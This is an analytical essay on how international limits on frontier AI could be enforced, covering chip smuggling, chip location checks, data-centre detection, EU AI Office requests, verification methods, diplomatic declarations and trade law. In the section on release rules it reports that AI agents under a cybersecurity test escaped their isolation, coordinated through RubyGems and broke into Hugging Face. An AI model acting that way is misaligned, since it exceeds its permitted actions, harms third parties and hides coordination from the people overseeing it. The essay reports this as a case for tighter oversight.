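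According to the US Department of Justice (2026), prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration by November 2026. Investigations can be slow. BIS began looking into the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, but 17 months later the government had still announced no charges against it.

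Prosecutions don't reveal how many smugglers escape. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site. That could be as much as a third of China's computing capacity. The range is too wide to tell whether the controls leak moderately or very badly.

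Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that would be harder to pass with dummy servers. An inspector would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If the owner had secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that it could not produce. If it had sold only 1%, the inspector would need to request about 300 for the same chance. The method requires a register of who owns each chip, which does not yet exist, and staff who can recognise a counterfeit.

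A chip's response time can also help locate it. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less normally means the chip is within 1,000 km. If a chip answers a server in Singapore that quickly, it is almost certainly not in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away.

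Researchers have tested a basic version of location checks on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. But the checks work only once a chip is installed and connected, and an owner might defeat them by rerouting signals or hacking the server. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

### Large data centres

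A state controls access to data centres on its territory, but other states can look for them from space. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large, visible sites.

Large data centres are much easier to detect than small ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Large sites need distinctive cooling towers, while a site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

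The table shows what each size of site could train, assuming an H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40% of that capacity.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | Probably not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | No |
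| 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 years | 50 years | No |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore reach the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty (Scher et al.) within about a month. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. That would make such a site illegal, but to enforce the ban, governments would first have to find the existing chips.

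Electricity records could help with the search if the host state and its power companies cooperated. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if its owner hides it.

### Cloud services

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could apparently still rent them in countries such as Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had once advised that providing computing power was not itself an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

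An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At the rate assumed in the table, that many chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 39 days.

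A cloud company can tell from its records who a customer is and how much capacity it rents, but not necessarily what it does with the chips. Under the American rule, suppliers should find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. But a customer might still use shell companies, or rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected providers.

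The rule is too new to have an enforcement record. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it believed it needed one. Host countries could make enforcement easier. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

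### Market access and the EU's first requests

The EU is the furthest along in using access to its market as a checkpoint. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.)

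One set of requests, sent to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Chinese companies also received requests, and the Commission was reviewing the replies in October. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

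The AI Office can fine a company for a misleading answer. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about tests or training that a company left out of its answer. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

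So far, the EU has shown that it can get foreign developers to answer questions, which is comparable to a port officer reading a ship's certificates. The replies alone don't show whether the EU would catch a false answer, or whether it would keep a leading model off its market if the US government objected.

### What a release rule cannot reach

A coalition can withhold new chips and cloud services from a company abroad, but the company can still train models at home on chips it already has. A release rule doesn't cover models that the company keeps for internal use, and these can still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Etailment wrote that agents had also reportedly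 used the software platform RubyGems to communicate before the break-in.

A release rule would not have prevented this, because the agents attacked during a test. It could lead to more such tests, since developers would have to show that a model was safe before selling it. Preventing similar attacks would require rules on how developers isolate models under test, and inspectors who could enter their facilities. The EU's law partly meets this need. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that it covers a model's whole life cycle, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the law gives the EU little leverage over a developer that does not plan to sell in Europe.

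Rules are hard to enforce once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall every copy. The EU's safety duties apply to the most advanced models even when their developers publish them under an open licence. But those duties fall on the original developer, and someone with a copy could remove the model's safeguards in a country with no such rules. Any effective check on an open model therefore has to come before publication.

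### What documents can show, and what needs technical verification

Auditors can use documents to check whether a company has a security plan, has published a summary of its training data or knows who owns its customers. They can also interview staff and compare the documents with invoices. But a company can leave a training run out of its records, so checking compliance with a limit on training compute also requires evidence from the chips.

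Under one proposal, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector would repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and check whether the results matched the saved copies. This could reveal a false description of a training run, but not a run that the developer never declared.

Inspectors could also measure a cluster's power use and data traffic from outside the chips, to help distinguish training from answering users' questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to measure the data traffic. Such a method would matter in an agreement between rivals, since neither the United States nor China would want to rely on a monitoring chip made by the other.

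| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | Whether declared activities and customers comply | In use |
| Inspecting a site | Whether the declared chips are there and working | In use, but costly |
| Requesting random chips | Whether chips are still in the permitted country | Not yet in use for chip exports |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a connected chip is | Prototype tested |
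| Repeating declared training | Whether the developer described a run accurately | Under research |
| Monitoring devices on or near chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | In development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies physical inspection as deployable now. It cites a judgement that the highest level of auditing, meant to detect active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could require the owner to switch the chips off. Confirming that a data centre is off is much easier than confirming that it is running only permitted work.

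None of this helps with undeclared sites. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, monitoring known chips cannot rule out training in secret data centres. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq before 1991, when they concentrated on inspecting individual facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. Afterwards, they began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

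### Whether enforcement is feasible

The argument that these rules could be enforced is that a frontier developer needs thousands of chips from a few factories, a large power supply, and skilled staff who might report a violation. More than three-quarters of existing frontier chips already have a known owner. If governments registered every new chip, the number with unknown owners would stop growing, and those chips would matter less as they became obsolete.

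Supporters can also argue that smuggling under American export controls is poor evidence of how a treaty that included China would work. One small agency now tries to keep chips out of a country whose companies want them and whose government has little reason to help. Under a treaty, Chinese authorities would be obliged to find illegal chips themselves, as they were with illegal CFC-11 plants. This is a good argument for an American–Chinese agreement, but not for a coalition that leaves either country out.

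The case against feasibility is that training a given model takes less and less compute, which makes a secret training run easier to hide. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that 10,000 chips can train in a month today would need only 1,000 chips in about two years. Satellites usually find sites of the current size but would probably miss the smaller one. After about four years, 100 chips in a container would be enough. Faster chips would shorten these times. MIRI's plan would limit research to slow this decline in the compute needed.

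Governments are also better at secrecy than companies. An army can guard a site, close the airspace above it and falsify its electricity records. Few governments would let foreign inspectors into a military data centre, and the EU's law excludes systems used only for military purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips may have no known owner, so a state could perhaps equip a large secret site without buying any more.

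The optimists are probably right about the largest training runs over the next few years. The pessimists have the better argument about keeping a particular capability out of reach for decades. Better measurements could narrow the disagreement:

- **The fall in compute needed for a fixed capability.** A tenfold fall would take about 3.3 years if efficiency doubled annually, but only 1.7 years if it quadrupled.
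- **The smallest site that a search can find.** One government could conceal data centres of several sizes on its territory and invite another to look for them.
- **The number of missing chips.** A registry and random requests could narrow Epoch AI's range for smuggling and show how large a secret site could be.
- **The error rate of inspections.** Testers could mix dummy servers with real ones, or reroute a chip's signals, and count how often inspectors noticed.
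- **The loss from spreading training across small sites.** If the loss is small, finding large buildings will matter much less.
- **The accuracy of companies' answers.** The AI Office could compare developers' replies with its own tests of the same models.

The search trial would probably be the most informative. If searchers regularly missed sites with 10,000 chips, a determined state could already secretly exceed a limit of 10^25 operations within about a month. If they could reliably find sites with 1,000 chips, the limit would remain enforceable for about two years longer than with satellite images alone, assuming efficiency tripled each year.

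## Evidence on who would join an AI agreement, and on what terms

A limit on frontier AI depends heavily on which governments accept it, because inspectors could find hidden data centres far more easily with the host government's help. In the autumn of 2026, three groups of states signed declarations about advanced AI. None creates a binding rule on training or release, but they show which governments were willing to sign which statements.

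| Declaration | States that signed | Some of the absentees | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | United States, China, India, Japan, France, United Kingdom | Testing, common standards and a possible international institution |
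| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | United States, China, India, Germany | Evaluation, incident reports and developers' responsibilities |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | China, Canada, all EU states | Protection of AI supply chains |

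No state is on all three lists, but Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the American-led declaration, and Japan and the United Kingdom signed both November texts. A coalition for stricter rules would probably need several governments that also want to keep close ties with the United States.

### What the signatories agreed to

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the September initiative. Its text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

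The most ambitious request is that United Nations members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This commits governments to little, because they can explore an institution for years without creating one. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also notes that the text does not call outright for slower development.

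The initiative has kept some momentum. According to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting in October, and experts were then to study possible international mechanisms, though attending is weaker evidence of support than signing.

Fewer states signed the Paris Declaration, but nine companies also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to keeping the means to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This commitment applies before a model's release, a period that a rule on releases would not cover. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format.

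Many of the commitments are qualified. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much of the choice to them. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the promise is only as demanding as those standards. The declaration names no penalties. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how much the declaration can achieve without them or the two leading AI powers.

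The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, by contrast, declare a shared interest in protecting sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, and in protecting the ports, networks and power supplies that AI depends on. They all belong to Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects including "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and the adoption of AI in key sectors.

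States that cooperate against chip smuggling could later use the same registers and inspections to enforce a limit on training. But the declaration does not commit them to do so, and a government that joined to get more AI might not want to help restrict it. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

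China's government objected to the declaration. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. A coalition that relied on the Pax Silica states for enforcement would have to convince China that the coalition was not simply joining an American effort to hold China back.

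### What the United States and China have discussed

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the US and Chinese governments would hold talks on AI by November. (The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. According to VOA, the mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November.

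Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration with President Putin, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear risks, fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and international courts, but not AI. The passage on courts calls state consent "of paramount importance". The three leaders were thinking of the International Criminal Court, but governments that hold this view are unlikely to join a treaty in which others could outvote them.

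The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he told CNBC both presidents wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems.

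Trump also announced that day that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement was still a notable change, because Trump had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

These talks could reduce the risk of misunderstanding after an incident, and regular contact might make later agreements easier. But so far they cover warnings, testing methods and military uses of AI, not limits on what companies may train or release. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which Guo thinks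 left Trump less able to deliver what he had promised.

### Would the September signatories be enough?

The proposed middle-power treaty would take effect when its members together had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The September signatories have not endorsed that treaty, and supporting a statement is much easier than accepting trade restrictions. But their combined size shows how far a willing coalition might be from that threshold.

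The table uses rounded estimates for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates. The world totals are about $111 trillion and 8.1 billion people.

| Group | GDP | Share of world GDP | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 EU states that signed | $9.0 trillion | 8% | 171 million | 2% |
| 12 other states that signed | $7.8 trillion | 7% | 322 million | 4% |
| **All 20 signatory states** | $16.8 trillion | 15% | 493 million | 6% |
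| 19 remaining EU states | $10.4 trillion | 9% | 279 million | 3% |
| **Signatories and all EU states** | $27.2 trillion | 24% | 772 million | 9% |

The 20 states would miss both thresholds. With the rest of the EU, they would pass the GDP threshold but have less than half the required population. Adding the other Paris signatories (Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone) would bring the group to about 31% of GDP and 12% of population.

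The result also depends on how GDP is measured. Purchasing-power estimates, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, would put the signatories and all EU states close to 20%, leaving them little margin.

The signatories and the EU would need about 850 million more people to reach the population threshold. India alone has about 1.45 billion, but it signed only the San Francisco Declaration. Without India or China, the group could reach the threshold by adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, though Brazil has signed the Chinese-led agreement in Shanghai. A coalition of mostly rich countries would therefore have to offer something that large developing countries want.

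The group is also less independent than its economic weight suggests. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Евросоюз присоединился к проекту Pax Silica, заявили в Еврокомиссии* (2026). The EU, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates together account for about four-fifths of the larger group's GDP, and they would be pressuring a partner whose technology they were trying to secure.

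### Closing the market to outsiders

A group with 24% of world GDP would be an important market for any AI company. If its members admitted only models that had passed common tests, developers would have a good reason to take the tests.

However, Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards are mainly customers of the leading AI companies, not their hosts. Shutting out a leading American model would therefore hurt the coalition's own businesses as well as the developer. The threat to do so would be more credible if members could rely more on the coalition's own developers, such as Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere.

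The United States could retaliate by restricting the supply of chips and data centres, as well as by imposing the kinds of sanctions and tariffs it threatened over shipping. KJZZ reports that Trump announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad. If he applied these penalties broadly, he could reduce the computing power available to a coalition without mentioning its AI rules.

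Being a US partner offers limited protection, since Washington can evidently change the terms on which its partners get chips, and do so very quickly. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department issued its new rule on chips for overseas data centres, and CNA lists Singapore among the countries for which exporters would need licences.

China has leverage too. After the United States extended its export restrictions in September 2025, China responded with broad controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need. Both sides suspended these measures under a truce. A coalition that cut China off from AI technology might face the same response and have less to offer in return for a truce.

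European leaders are trying to reduce this dependence. In December 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI and chips, and ASML and Mistral plan to build computing capacity in Europe. But the same companies want looser European regulation, so a stronger European industry might make strict rules less popular in Europe even if it made them more credible to other countries.

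ASML's chip-making machines are probably the coalition's strongest source of pressure. But IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the company gets only about 1% of its revenue from Europe. Its most advanced machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. If the Netherlands stopped those exports, Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would suffer before any AI developer did. The Dutch and French governments already oppose the American MATCH Act, a bill that would further restrict ASML's sales to China, so they seem unlikely to accept much larger losses voluntarily.

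### Help, shared technology and more time

Countries with little AI industry care more about getting access to the technology than about threats. The September call reflects this in its request that states not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Members could offer computing time, approved models or lower prices to states that join. For Kenya or South Africa, this might outweigh the burden of complying, since neither has a leading developer to restrain.

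But the United States and China can make similar offers with more chips and better models. A developing country could take help from one of them without accepting any limit. So the coalition would have to offer something those two do not, such as a say in the rules or a guarantee that a political dispute would not end the supply.

Technical help would be cheaper to provide. Many governments have nobody who can judge a developer's safety tests, and the Paris Declaration supports making evaluation methods and results more accessible across regions. A shared testing centre could let 20 small states apply the same rule without each hiring its own specialists. Payments could cover the extra costs of compliance, as they do under the ozone fund. Such support would make it easier for willing states to join, but would do little to persuade a government that thinks the limit is a mistake.

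Giving some states more time to comply could also help, as it did in the ozone treaty, but a delay is riskier for AI. Suppose a state gets two extra years before a training limit applies to it. If training efficiency triples each year, companies there could build the same model with a ninth of the computing power by the end of the delay, and foreign developers might move there to do so. Members could avoid this by applying the training limit to everyone from the start and delaying only the duties that need staff and money, such as reporting and inspection.

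### What trade law would allow

Under world trade law, chips are goods, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies to them. Access to an AI model over the internet is probably a service, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Both agreements normally require a member of the World Trade Organization to treat all other members alike, and the GATT also forbids most bans on imports and exports.

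The agreement on services is looser in that a state must open its market and treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones only in the sectors it has listed. Many states listed computer services decades ago, and lawyers could disagree about whether those entries cover frontier AI.

If the coalition barred every model from countries outside the treaty, it would exclude an American model even if that model had passed the same tests as a French one. That would be discrimination by origin. If the coalition instead barred every model that had not passed the tests, an American company could sell its model by passing them, whatever its government thought of the treaty. This second rule would be much easier to defend, but it would put less pressure on the American government to join.

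Both agreements have general exceptions, for health among other things, but a state that relies on them must not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a disguise for protecting its own industry. Two disputes show what this can require:

- **Shrimp.** The United States banned imports from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the trade organisation's Appellate Body ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because it had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries. It made the scheme more flexible and tried to negotiate with the others, and the Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001.
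- **Online gambling.** In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. But the United States lost on one point because it had not shown that it applied the restriction equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

A coalition should therefore negotiate with the United States and China before restricting their models, and recognise foreign tests that give comparable protection. It could not safely exempt its own companies. A training limit would be harder to justify than a test of the finished model, because the coalition would have to show why the way a company trained a model matters to people in the importing country.

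The security exceptions are less predictable. They let a state protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute over transit through Russia, a panel found that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Fear of a future AI disaster might not qualify. The exceptions also cover action to carry out duties under the United Nations Charter, but the Security Council would have to impose those duties, and the United States and China can each veto them.

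The United States maintains that each country can judge its own security interests, so denying others that freedom would be awkward. But the WTO's Appellate Body has heard no appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A state that loses a case can therefore leave it unresolved by appealing. Even if the coalition's restrictions were lawful, trade law might not protect the coalition from years of retaliation.

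### Who should move first

Supporters of moving first as a coalition argue that waiting for the superpowers wastes time and leaves everyone else exposed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this reason for signing the September call: "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". Støre contrasted leaders who asked where they could take responsibility with an American president who seemed to care only about beating China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global body to help set rules.

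Others think the United States and China must agree first, because they host the leading developers. Many analysts say a global standards body would have little effect without those two governments. Trump's "joint guardrails" fit this approach. Two governments can agree faster than 20 and would not have to compensate dozens of smaller states, but the other governments would have no assurance that the guardrails protected their citizens too.

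Some politicians would rely on national or regional law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". A national law doesn't need other countries' agreement and can carry real penalties. But about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks.

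The Trump administration opposes binding global rules. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the United Nations that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new global governance structures. Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

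This position has some merit, because a treaty that restrained law-abiding states while others cheated could make its members less safe. But a lead offers little protection from an accident in the leading country's own laboratories. The administration also does not oppose all cooperation, since Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. He could consistently reject a global regulator and still accept an agreement with China that left each government free to interpret it.

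Much of the dispute over who should go first depends on which rule is proposed. A coalition can start requiring tests and incident reports in its own market now, and would gain some protection even if nobody followed, whereas a training limit needs at least one superpower to join. If the coalition moves early, weak common standards could become an excuse for not adopting stronger ones, as happened with aviation carbon, but if it waits, the American–Chinese talks may never reach limits on training or release. For tests and incident reports, waiting seems riskier, since a coalition can reduce the risk of moving early by including in its first standards a date for tightening them.

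### What joining would not settle

A superpower that joined could still try to exempt itself from part of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can make a reservation when it joins, which excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or it would defeat the treaty's purpose. For example, a state might accept a limit on training compute but count only initial training toward it. The ozone treaty allows no reservations. Such a ban would be safer for an AI treaty but might keep some states from joining.

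A right to opt out raises the same problem whenever the parties tighten a limit. One compromise would let states opt out of new administrative duties but not of changes to the limit. Governments with leading developers might accept this if the voting rules also gave them some protection.

Withdrawal is harder to prevent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A similar clause for AI would give the other parties very little time to respond. At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, a state with 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations within about a month of leaving. Longer notice would help, and so would a rule that chips and models obtained through the treaty stay under inspection after a state leaves.

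Military exemptions may be the hardest question, because governments will be least willing to let rivals inspect their armed forces. The understanding that Bessent described does not make clear whether a commander could approve an entire operation or would have to approve each attack, as Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

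Even a clear rule on military decisions would not limit the training of military models. The same general-purpose model can write software for a bank or plan a cyberattack, so a government could move a prohibited project to its defence ministry and call it military. The treaty could instead allow each state a fixed number of chips for military use and count the chips without inspecting what they are used for. But 10,000 H100s would be enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month, and the states whose participation matters most might reject a much smaller allowance.
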